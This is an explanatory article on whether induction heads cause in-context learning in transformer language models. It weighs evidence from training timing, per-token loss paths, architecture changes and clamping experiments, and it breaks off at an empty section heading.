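# Do induction heads cause in-context learning? The evidence from training timing and architecture changes

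## Induction heads and the measurement of in-context learning

In-context learning is the improvement in a language model's predictions as it processes more of a text, without any change to its weights. For example, a model can predict a character's surname more easily on the second page of a novel if the first page introduced it. Similarly, if a prompt pairs several English sentences with their French translations, the model is more likely to translate the next sentence into French. Researchers noticed the effect in OpenAI's GPT-2, and it drew wide attention with the much larger GPT-3.

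Induction heads are the best-known candidate for the mechanism behind in-context learning. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever came after it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first described them in very small models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Less than three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in models of any size.

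### Prediction, loss and attention

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct token, measured in nats. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is one half, and 3.0 if it is one in twenty. Most published losses are averages over whole texts, but researchers can also average the loss at a single position, such as the 500th token, over many texts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported loss in both ways, and Olsson and colleagues took their measure of in-context learning from that paper.

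The models are transformers, which keep one vector for each position in the text. Each vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, then passes through a stack of layers. A layer normally has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector, so the output of earlier layers remains available to later ones. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into logits, one raw score per vocabulary token, and turns those into probabilities. Much of the early work used attention-only models, which leave out the MLPs, because their mathematics is simple enough to write down in full.

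An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of every position so far, and a softmax turns these products into attention weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Queries and keys therefore determine where the head attends, while values and the output matrix determine what it copies from there. These two functions use separate learned weights, and an induction head needs both sets to be configured in a particular way.

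### The two-head circuit

Both Anthropic papers use the opening of the first Harry Potter book as a test text, in which "Mrs Dursley" turns up repeatedly. Suppose the model has processed "Mrs Dursley" once and has now reached another "Mrs". (A real tokeniser splits "Dursley" into several pieces, starting with "D"; it is simpler to treat it as one token here.)

First, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one just before it and writes the earlier token's identity into the residual stream. At "Dursley", it therefore adds the information that the previous token was "Mrs". This information occupies different dimensions from those that encode "Dursley" itself, so the position now carries both.

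The induction head sits in a later layer and computes its keys from the marks. At the new "Mrs", its query encodes "Mrs". The key at "Dursley" matches best because of the mark there, so the head attends to "Dursley". The value vector carries that token's identity, and the output matrix turns this into a higher logit for "Dursley" as the next token. If "Mrs" has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

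Composition is when a later head uses an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values. The circuit above uses the keys. The only significant composition that Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer attention-only model was also through the keys, between a single previous-token head in the first layer and several induction heads in the second. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of another circuit that produces the same behaviour. In that circuit, the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, and the later head shifts the position forward by one. This also requires two heads in sequence, but it only works in models that store positions in the residual stream, and the models Olsson and colleagues trained do not.

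The circuit does not depend on what the tokens mean. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving their model the same sequence of random tokens three times in a row, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Because the circuit ignores meaning, it also predicts the wrong token whenever a text departs from its earlier pattern. For example, when "Mrs Potter" first appears later in the Harry Potter passage, the circuit raises the probability of "Dursley" after "Mrs".

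In a comment that appeared with the Olsson paper, Adam Scherlis of the research group Redwood Research described a test of how much of these heads' behaviour the simple story captures in two-layer attention-only models. Redwood replaced each head's real attention pattern with the idealised one and compared the result with removing the head. The idealised pattern recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head it recovered about 65%, and another 10% once the pattern also included matches on two preceding tokens, which leaves roughly a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained. The rule is still complete enough to build a working induction circuit, which Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) wrote by hand into an otherwise random 12-layer model in *What Survives the Reset*.

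### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer of a transformer, the key at "Dursley" depends only on that token and its position. No earlier head has added the information that "Mrs" came before it, so a query for tokens that follow "Mrs" cannot match this key.

One-layer models can copy earlier tokens, but only crudely. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer attention-only model amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus "skip-trigram" rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Most heads in their model used these rules to copy an earlier token into places where it was already plausible. Such a model could learn to predict "Dursley" after "Mrs" when "Dursley" has occurred earlier, but only if it had learned in training that "Dursley" can plausibly follow "Mrs". On random tokens, it would have no such learned pairings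 to use.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this formally in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. For a single layer to solve it on texts of length n, the number of heads times the vector width times the bits of precision per number must grow at least in proportion to n. Two layers can solve it with a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of n.

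The proof uses a text that alternates between markers and random bits and ends with a question mark. Exactly one of the markers is also a question mark, and the correct output is the bit right after it. In a single layer, the bits' contribution to the final position's weighted average does not depend on which marker is the question mark. The layer therefore extracts the same summary of the bits wherever that marker is, and the summary's size is roughly heads times width times precision. If the summary is smaller than the number of bits, it cannot hold the answer for every possible location of the marker.

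This theorem describes how model size must grow with context length, and it does not rule out induction in every one-layer model. The small models in the Olsson paper have 12 heads per layer, a width of 768 and a context of 8,192 tokens. Heads times width is 9,216, which exceeds the context length even before multiplying by precision, so the theorem leaves open whether a one-layer model of that size could perform induction. The evidence that such models don't do so in practice comes from training them. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task while two-layer models learned it.

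### Scoring the heads

Researchers can read the circuit directly off the weights of a small attention-only model. This is much harder in large models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that induction would predict next (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). They use random tokens to exclude heads that merely copy plausible words.

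The prefix-matching score is computed on sequences that contain a start token followed by 25 random tokens repeated four times, with the most and least common tokens excluded. If token 4,017 comes right before token 88, an induction head should attend back to 88 when 4,017 appears again. The score is the average attention a head gives to the tokens it should attend to, over ten such sequences, and can range from 0 to 1.

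The copying score uses 25 random tokens without the repeats. Olsson and colleagues convert what the head writes into the residual stream directly into logits, skipping any later layers. They subtract the mean logit, set negative values to zero, and compute the attended token's share of the remaining increase across all tokens in the sample. They then rescale the result so that −1 means the head raises only other tokens and 1 means it raises only the attended one. A head in their 13-billion-parameter model that copies repeated text word for word scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. The copying score adds information because a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers score well on prefix matching but have a negative copying score. These heads attend to the right token but lower its probability.

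No natural threshold separates induction heads from other heads. Fittschen and colleagues, whose version of the test uses 128 random tokens repeated once, count any head with a prefix-matching score above 0.3. An untrained model scores about 0.006. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead count the top 2% of heads in each model. Either way, the score measures where a head attends on artificial text, not how much it matters to predictions on real text, which is the point in dispute.

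### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning on 10,000 excerpts of 512 tokens each. Their in-context learning score is the average loss at token 500 minus that at token 50. Later tokens are easier to predict, so the score is negative, and it is simpler to quote its size as the amount of in-context learning. They concede that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. The first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify a text's language and document type, and token 500 is near the end of the excerpt. Other choices of position did not change their conclusions.

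Suppose a model has an average loss of 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 nats at token 500. The score is −0.4, or 0.4 nats of in-context learning. Since loss is a logarithm, the model puts about e^0.4, or 1.5, times as much probability on the correct token at position 500 as at position 50, going from about 5% to 7.4%. These probabilities are geometric means, which can hide a very uneven pattern. If one token in ten went from a probability of 1% to 55% and the other nine did not change, the average gain would also be 0.4 nats. Induction should produce uneven gains like these, large on repeated phrases and absent elsewhere.

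The score also depends only on the difference between the two losses, so a model with losses of 2.5 and 2.1 has the same 0.4 nats as the one above, although it predicts better at both positions. Damaging a model can even raise its score. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small attention-only models, and the score rose in most cases where the removed head was not an induction head. Their explanation is that some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge of the language and from the context, so a model that has lost some of that knowledge benefits more from the context.

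Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean accuracy on a task that the prompt demonstrates with a few worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling the same heads affects this few-shot accuracy and the score above differently, and they suggest calling the score "token-loss difference" to distinguish the two.

### The weak and strong hypotheses

The weak form of the hypothesis is that induction heads contribute some of a model's in-context learning. This is hard to doubt once the circuit is known to exist, because real text repeats itself a great deal. In the training data for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), a model could correctly predict 31.7% of tokens by finding an earlier matching pair of tokens and copying. A head that does this must help with some of those tokens, and more often late in a text than early, because there is more to copy from. Olsson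 and colleagues acknowledge that this argument doesn't show how large the contribution is.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In large models, this requires the heads to do more than literal repetition, which seems too narrow to explain everything such a model picks up from its context. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same heads also match and copy tokens that are merely similar, such as the same word in another language. They rated their evidence for the strong form as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational in large ones.

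Two of Olsson and colleagues' six arguments come from observing and altering the training process. The first, co-occurrence, is that induction heads form and the in-context learning score jumps in the same short stretch early in training, which they call the phase change. But something else in that stretch might have caused both. The second argument, co-perturbation, is meant to answer this objection. They changed the architecture to use a "smeared key", which blends each token's key with the key of the token before it. This makes induction heads easier to form, and the gain in in-context learning shifted as well.

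## The two appear together during training

The co-occurrence argument began when Chris Olah, one of the Anthropic researchers, noticed a small bump early in the loss curve of a two-layer model. He suggested looking at which predictions changed most across the bump, and connected the bump to in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues then studied the same event in 34 models. They used one training run per model and repeated their measurements on each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

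### The models and their training

Most of the detailed evidence comes from twelve small models with one to six layers, six of them attention-only and six with MLPs. Each trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens of web pages, books and some smaller collections, with Python code making up roughly 10% of the data. No model processed the same text twice. The researchers saved 200 checkpoints per model, one every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. A change that takes two billion tokens therefore spans about 40 checkpoints, enough to follow how it develops.

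The remaining models are the small models retrained on a different dataset, the smeared-key models with their controls, and six full-scale models with up to 13 billion parameters. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, so their timing is much less certain.

All models trained on a given dataset processed the same examples in the same order, so a difference between two such models cannot come from the data. The shared order also makes their agreement less informative, because a stretch of data unusually rich in repeated text might push every model towards induction heads at the same moment.

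Olsson and colleagues trained another set of the small models on internet books alone, and the phase change developed in the same way, so a quirk in the order of one dataset is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study didn't repeat runs of the same model from different random starting weights, so it can't show how much the timing varies by chance.

### The score, the heads and the loss

Early in training, the models have less than 0.15 nats of in-context learning. This rises to roughly 0.4 nats within a short window and stays there for the rest of training. Equivalently, the models go from giving the correct token at most 1.16 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on average, to giving it about 1.5 times as much. Olsson and colleagues found this surprising, since most abilities improve gradually with training and with model size.

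A jump in the difference between two positions could be peculiar to those positions, so the researchers also averaged the loss at each position and calculated how quickly it falls as the logarithm of the position rises. This rate is roughly the benefit of lengthening the preceding text by a fixed percentage. Before the window, the loss largely stops improving around token 50, so a model with 400 tokens of context predicts hardly better than one with 50. After the window, the loss keeps falling well past that point. If the 0.4 nats were spread evenly over the tenfold increase from token 50 to token 500, each doubling of the context would lower the loss by about 0.12 nats.

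The prefix-matching scores of some heads jump in the same window. In the small attention-only models, these heads are in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, more of them are in the second-to-last. The researchers also tracked how strongly a head matches the current token against what earlier previous-token heads have written, which is the composition an ordinary induction head needs. They calculated this mainly from the weights, using an example text only to identify the previous-token heads. In the small models, this measure correlates well with the prefix-matching score, so the scores probably reflect the circuit itself and not an unrelated mechanism that attends to the right place.

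The average loss also changes during the window. A loss curve typically falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly, but here the fall speeds up for a while before slowing again, producing the bump that Olah noticed. Olsson and colleagues describe it as the only place in training where the curve is not convex (its slope doesn't steadily flatten). That is slightly too strong, because they also report an unexplained spike in the loss of the six-layer model with MLPs, and a slight kink in the curves of all the small models at around 5 billion tokens, when the training schedule reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

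Even so, whatever happens in the window must affect a great many predictions, because the bump is visible in the average loss. That average covers many thousands of tokens of every kind, so learning a narrower skill such as arithmetic would barely change it.

One-layer models never form induction heads, never develop much in-context learning, and have no bump in their loss. In the small models, the loss curves of deeper models first separate from that of a one-layer model at the bump. We would expect this pattern if induction heads are responsible, because they need two heads in sequence, which one layer can't provide. But one-layer models also lack every other mechanism that needs two layers, and Olsson and colleagues call the comparison "pretty weak evidence" on its own.

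### Where the window lies

The main text of the paper gives the window as roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but the description of the small models gives it as approximately 1 to 3 billion. The ranges overlap only between 2.5 and 3 billion, and the paper does not explain why they differ. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the co-occurrence, since each comparison is between measurements on the same model. It matters more for deciding whether other training events, such as the gradual increase in the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens, fall inside the window.

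The researchers chose the window using the rate of change of the in-context learning score, so the score jumps inside it by construction. The finding is that the rise in prefix-matching scores and the bump also occur inside the window, even though the researchers used neither to set its limits.

### Per-token losses as a path

Average loss can fall by the same amount whether a model gets slightly better at everything or much better at some tokens and worse at others. To separate these cases, Olsson and colleagues used per-token loss vectors. They took 10,000 excerpts and chose one random position in each, keeping the same positions for every model. A checkpoint's vector is the list of its losses on those 10,000 tokens. Because the vector depends only on what the model predicts, not on how it does so, it can be used to compare models with different numbers of layers.

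Nobody can plot 10,000 dimensions, so the researchers reduced them to two with principal component analysis (PCA):

1. They stacked the lists from all checkpoints of the twelve small models into one table, with 2,400 rows (one per checkpoint) and 10,000 columns (one per token).
2. PCA subtracts the average of each column and finds the direction in which the rows differ most. This direction, the first principal component, is a set of 10,000 weights, and a checkpoint's coordinate along it is the weighted sum of its losses.
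3. The second component is the direction, at right angles to the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.
4. Each checkpoint becomes a point with two coordinates. Joining a model's points in order gives its path through training.

A made-up example with two tokens shows why a path might turn. Suppose the losses on both tokens start at 8 nats and fall together to 5, so the path is a straight line. The model then learns to copy, which lowers the loss on one token to 2 but raises the loss on the other to 6. The average loss still falls, from 5 to 4, but the path turns sharply.

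The paths of the real models also turn abruptly in the same window as the other changes. The one-layer models are again the exception. Olsson and colleagues conclude that whatever happens when in-context learning improves is the main departure from the models' basic course of training.

This plot needs careful reading because even a purely random walk gives smooth, curved paths under PCA. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved this. If a long walk in very many dimensions has n steps, its coordinate on component k at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The first coordinate moves steadily from one extreme to the other, while the second goes down and comes back up. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola that turns around at the halfway point, although nothing about the walk changes there. The first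 two components also account for about 76% of the variation, so the plot seems to capture most of what is going on.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues list the Olsson paper among the uses of this technique and warn that turning points are not necessarily meaningful. They trusted the turns in their own plots only because a separate measure of loss changed direction at the same time. The plots also looked fairly different when they spaced the checkpoints evenly rather than logarithmically.

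The turn in the Anthropic plots is probably real. It is abrupt, whereas the random-walk curve is smooth, and in the small models it comes in the first third of training rather than halfway through. The one-layer models were trained on the same data in the same order and don't show it. But the turn adds less evidence than listing it as one of four simultaneous changes suggests, because the in-context learning score, the loss curve and the PCA path all summarize the same models' losses on the same 10,000 excerpts. A large enough change in those losses would probably show up in all three. Only the prefix-matching score comes from a separate measurement, on random tokens. So the study establishes that the models' predictions and the attention of certain heads change at the same time.

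### "The Dursleys" and "Mrs Potter"

Olsson and colleagues compared models' predictions on the Harry Potter passage at the start and end of the window. Most of the differences were on tokens that appear several times in the passage. By the end of the window, the models were better at predicting repeated sequences of tokens but worse when a familiar token had a new continuation.

The researchers tracked the loss on two tokens throughout training. One is "leys", the last of four tokens in "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times in the text. The loss on this token drops sharply during the window. An induction head would produce this effect by copying "leys" from an earlier occurrence of the phrase.

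The other is the first token of "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", where induction wrongly favours "Dursley". The loss on this token rises during the window.

The second token, "Potter", is more informative. Almost any improvement in a language model could make "leys" easier to predict, including better knowledge of English names or of this popular book, but very few would make "Potter" harder to predict. A model that copies what followed the last "Mrs" should get worse at predicting "Potter" when the copying begins.

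The error shows that the model has started to copy continuations from the context, but not that induction heads do the copying, since any mechanism that copies in this way would make the same error. The passage is also a single example, which Olsson and colleagues chose for fun and present as an illustration. For systematic evidence, they refer to their experiments on removing heads from the small models. Removing an induction head changed the losses on the 10,000 test tokens in roughly the opposite direction to the change across the window, which links these heads to the new behaviour more directly than timing can.

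### The same sequence in a separate study

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the training of a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a public text collection. They divided the training into stages using estimates of the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly a low loss constrains the weights. The coefficient is low if many small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. They placed a boundary wherever the coefficient levelled off, without reference to attention heads or in-context learning, and only then examined what the model had learned in each stage.

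| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common phrases of three and four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Two previous-token heads started to form in the first layer |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Two induction heads formed in the second layer, and the amount of in-context learning rose |

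This supports the co-occurrence because the stage boundaries, unlike the window in the Anthropic study, do not depend on the in-context learning score. Hoogland and colleagues also found similar stages when they retrained the model from other random starting points. However, their final stage in the table is 8,500 steps long, so the timing agrees only to within that many steps.

The study also found that, before the jump, the heads that would become previous-token and induction heads began to read from and write to shared dimensions of the residual stream. This happened between steps 900 and 6,500, before the attention patterns of the completed circuit appeared. The previous-token heads formed next, followed by the induction heads and the rise in in-context learning. This order suggests that previous-token heads are not enough to improve the score by themselves. The results come from one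 small model without MLPs, though, and the researchers do not claim that every transformer develops in the same way.

Later work often assumes that induction heads form early. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) assumes that they appear very early in models of every size with at least two layers and multiple heads. It cites the Olsson paper for this assumption, so the assumption is not further evidence.

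### From timing to cause

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form at the same time as a large rise in in-context learning, in many models of different sizes. They argue that two sharp changes are very unlikely to coincide so often by chance, so they are almost certainly connected. The simplest connection, in their view, is that the heads produce the rise.

The argument against chance is strong. If the two changes were unrelated and each could happen at any point in training, the induction heads in a small model would have about a one in five chance of forming within a given window of 2 billion tokens out of 10 billion. The odds of all ten small models with more than one layer showing the coincidence would be about one in ten million. This exaggerates the case, because the runs share their data and because models learn many things early in training, when unrelated changes are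 more likely to fall close together. But even if the coincidence were much more likely than this, pure chance would be a poor explanation.

The shared timing is stronger evidence that induction heads and in-context learning are connected in some way than that one causes the other. They could also appear together because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models might at this point acquire a more general ability to combine heads across layers, which could produce both. Finding the same timing in more models does little to decide between these explanations, because both predict it.

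The researchers report that over 75% of a model's final in-context learning forms in the window, and say one might "naively" take this as the amount for which induction heads are responsible. The rounded figures in the paper don't quite give this result. A rise from 0.15 to 0.4 nats is 0.25 nats, or 62.5% of the final amount. To reach 75%, a model that ends at 0.4 must start at 0.1 or below. The paper says only that the starting value is less than 0.15, which allows a start of 0.1 but doesn't imply it.

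Even an exact figure would measure how much the score improved during the window, not how much of that improvement came from induction heads. Suppose a model's score goes from 0.1 to 0.4 nats during the window. If only induction heads improve the score in that time, they have added 0.3 nats, or 75% of the total. Their true share could be higher still, since they may also have taken over some of the work of earlier, cruder copying rules. But if another mechanism forms in the same window and supplies half the gain, the induction heads have added only 0.15 nats, which is less than half of the total (37.5%). The score would follow the same curve in both cases. The 75% is therefore a lower limit on the induction heads' share only if nothing else in the window contributed to the gain.

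The score stays near 0.4 nats from the end of the window to the end of training, but other mechanisms may come to produce part of it. The loss at token 50 continues to fall, and a gain of 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their argument stronger for the phase change than for the finished model.

The balance between copying and other uses of the context can shift long after a window that closes at 5 billion tokens. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on prompts that define endings for made-up words. The model can answer correctly by applying the definitions, but copying the ending of the most similar example gives the wrong answer. Heads that favour the right answer overtook heads that favour the copied one between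 336 and 630 billion tokens of training. This test is different from the in-context learning score.

Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence from timing as "medium, correlational" for small attention-only models, small models with MLPs and large models alike. They apply this rating both to the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and to the claim that they contribute most of it. The rating looks generous for the second claim. Timing is good evidence that the heads and the in-context learning score are related, but it can't show how much of the gain comes from the heads and how much from whatever else forms in the same period of training.

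## Other changes in the same stretch of training

Another change in the same window weakens the case for induction heads only if it raises the in-context learning score independently of them. Suppose a model first learns composition between heads, which makes induction heads possible, and the induction heads then raise the score. Composition is the earlier cause, but there would be no gain without the induction heads. Now suppose composition also makes several other kinds of head possible, and each of these raises the score a little. The timing would look the same, but induction heads would cause only part of the gain.

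Olsson and colleagues list this second case among the reasons for caution. The training schedule and the shared order of the data raise further doubts. Later experiments have examined this window of training to find out which parts of the induction circuit form first and whether one of them triggers the others.

### Composition in general

The worry about composition is greater for larger models, which have more heads and so more ways to combine them. Olsson and colleagues point out that if all "composition heads" form at the same time, then above some model size the others could together contribute more to the gain than induction heads do. In two-layer attention-only models, the only other candidate they could find was the simple copying head, which one-layer models also have without ever showing the sudden gain in in-context learning.

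One way to test the idea is to see when other kinds of head appear. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did this for Pythia, a family of open models that trained on the same data for 300 billion tokens. Besides induction heads, they followed three kinds:

- Successor heads attend to an item in a series, such as "Thursday", and raise the probability of the next one.
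- Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of a word that has already appeared and that earlier layers strongly predict.
- Name-mover heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence.

In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and successor heads appeared at about the same time. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Copy-suppression heads developed on the same timescale, though at varying speeds.

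Other heads form at the same point in training as induction heads. A head that copies names from the context could well raise the in-context learning score on its own, since there are usually more names to copy by token 500 than by token 50. Tigges and colleagues did not measure that score, so it is unknown how much such heads raise it, if at all.

However, name-mover heads work with induction heads in a circuit that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Induction heads and "duplicate-token" heads supply information about the repeated name, other heads pass it on, and the name-mover heads use it to attend to "Mary" and copy that name. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, this circuit has no duplicate-token heads and relies on induction heads for the first step. One of that model's name-mover heads took on its role only after about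 4 billion tokens of training. If name-mover heads are of little use until induction heads exist, we would expect the name-movers to form at the same time as induction heads or slightly later, even without a common cause. Their contribution would then also depend on induction heads.

Successor heads fit the composition hypothesis less well. To raise "Friday" after attending to "Thursday", a head must encode what follows Thursday, but it doesn't obviously need anything from an earlier attention head. If these heads arrive together with induction heads, the reason may be that both are useful often enough for a model to learn them early. Tigges and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. On one theory of how models improve with scale, models learn skills in order of how often the training data requires them, so models of different sizes learn the same skill at about the same point. This would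 explain the shared timing without composition, but several separate changes would still fall in the window.

The Pythia data can't show the order of events. The checkpoints are at about 1.1 billion tokens, 2.1 billion, and every 2.1 billion after that, so only about four cover the range from 2 to 8 billion. Two kinds of head that formed a billion tokens apart could appear to form together. Tigges and colleagues also scored only the heads in the circuits for particular tasks, and they warn that the circuits they found at early checkpoints are generally not meaningful.

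Hoogland and colleagues measured composition itself, which gives more direct evidence. In their two-layer model, which processed about 102,000 tokens per step, the heads of the future induction circuit began to compose somewhere between 90 and 670 million tokens into training. The stage in which the in-context learning score improved began at about 870 million tokens.

The in-context learning score started to rise when the attention patterns of the finished induction heads appeared, not when composition began, which suggests that composition didn't improve in-context learning by itself. The composition also seems to have been specific to this circuit, because the induction heads' links to other first-layer heads weakened later in training. In this model, composition looks like a precondition for induction heads and not a separate source of the gain. But a model with two layers, eight heads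 per layer and no MLPs has little room for other combinations, so the result provides the least evidence about large models, where the hypothesis is most plausible.

Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key experiment is another partial reply. In-context learning still improves abruptly in a one-layer model with smeared keys, even though a one-layer model can't compose attention heads across layers.

In the same study, Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model and report a noticeable bump in its loss. The bump came early in training, around the time the model began to use position and suddenly improved on common phrases. Although the ordinary one-layer models in the Anthropic study had no bump, a bump evidently doesn't require induction heads or any composition between layers, which is a reason to put less weight on the bump in the loss curve.

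### The training schedule and the data order

Olsson and colleagues write in their main text that the window doesn't appear to match any scheduled change in training. But the window they give for the small models, 1 to 3 billion tokens, overlaps the warm-up, in which the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens. If the rise was linear, the learning rate went from two thirds of its full value to the full value during the first quarter of the window. The main text's window, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, starts after the warm-up but ends at about the point where the schedule reduced weight decay.

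A rising learning rate speeds up everything a model is learning at the time, so it could make two unrelated changes look sharper, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Ordinary one-layer models trained with the same warm-up and showed neither the jump nor the bump. The two-layer smeared-key models had the same schedule, but their gain came earlier. Hoogland and colleagues used a constant learning rate, and induction heads and in-context learning still appeared in the same stage.

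The co-occurrence therefore doesn't depend on a warm-up. However, Olsson and colleagues report no run with a different warm-up, so their results don't show how far the warm-up determined the timing in the Anthropic models.

In the two largest Anthropic models, with 24 and 40 layers, changes to the training schedule increased the number of tokens per step after 2.15 billion tokens. This is close to the start of the main text's window, and these models also have few checkpoints, so their timing is harder to interpret. The schedule changes are unlikely to have produced the co-occurrence, because the four smaller full-scale models show the same general pattern without them.

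The order of the data is a less serious problem. Olsson and colleagues ran a check on a second dataset, and Hoogland and colleagues did repeat runs that changed both the order of the batches and the starting weights. The first four stages appeared every time. Hoogland and colleagues show the loss and the local learning coefficient for all five runs, but their detailed measurements of attention heads come from only one. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds some evidence about the heads. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, previous-token heads emerged at roughly similar checkpoints with every random seed.

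These results make it unlikely that a chance run of repetitive text caused the changes. A stronger replication would track induction heads and the in-context learning score together over many data orders, which neither study does.

### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

An induction circuit has several parts, which all develop together in ordinary training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024) separated them by "clamping", or replacing chosen activations with ideal values from the first training step onwards. The rest of the network then learned as though the clamped part were already in place.

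In their task, each sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture that matched one of the first two. The network had to give the label of the matching picture. The researchers drew the labels at random for each sequence from a set of five, so memorising which label goes with which character did not help. The network was a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer, and the learning rate was constant.

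In ordinary training, the network first learned to split its probability between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, the loss dropped abruptly to almost zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

Even on this task, the network made some use of the context before it had induction heads. Spreading the probability evenly over all five labels gives a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, while spreading it over only the two labels in the context gives ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Limiting predictions to those two labels therefore removed 0.92 nats, more than half of the loss, and removing the remaining 0.69 required matching the pictures.

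To explain why the final drop is abrupt, Singh and colleagues used a toy model whose output is the product of three learned quantities. A simplified version has three numbers, a, b and c, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent changes a at a rate of bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. Each number changes slowly at first because the other two are small. As they grow, they speed each other up, and the loss falls suddenly after a long plateau. If b and c are instead clamped at 1, the initial rate is 0.9, about 90 times as fast, and a approaches its target smoothly from the start.

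The researchers then looked for the equivalents of a, b and c in the real network, using a single second-layer head to keep the circuit simple.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar phase change |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper phase change, about 75,000 iterations |
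| Copying the label to the output | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth fall |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three interacting parts produce the phase change: the previous-token step, matching queries to keys, and copying the label to the output. Earlier work focused on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy.

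When the researchers increased the number of labels, copying took much longer to learn but matching did not, and the phase change came later. When they increased the number of character classes, matching took longer to learn instead. The timing of the phase change therefore depends on how hard copying and matching are to learn from the data, as well as on when the model becomes able to compose heads.

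Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from normal training, gave each one a perfect induction attention pattern, and measured the loss. The result suggested that copying also developed in a phase change, although the clamped run had shown that it develops smoothly by itself. In normal training, copying doesn't develop until the other parts improve. A measurement that rises abruptly at the same time as the in-context learning score, such as the prefix-matching score, may therefore track one part of a joint change and not the part that triggered it.

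All three parts belong to the induction circuit, however, so this joint change is compatible with the claim that the circuit produces the gain. It mainly rules out the narrower claim that an induction head's attention pattern appears first and in-context learning follows. Without a previous-token head, a second-layer head would never form the right attention pattern, and without the copying step, that pattern would not be enough to produce the gain.

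One of the study's ablations is also relevant to the composition hypothesis. Three of the first-layer heads were previous-token heads, and the other five fed mainly into the values that the second layer copies, a different form of composition from the one that uses keys. Removing those five heads while preserving the second layer's attention patterns cut accuracy to 34%, whereas removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left it at 99.85%. So this small network developed a second kind of composition, but the induction heads used that kind too.

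The study can't show how much of a language model's in-context learning comes from induction heads, because its random labels make induction the only full solution to the task. No other mechanism could have produced the final drop. Clamping the whole previous-token step also made the remaining task a little easier, because the second layer no longer had to separate information that is normally mixed together.

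### What precedes the abrupt gain

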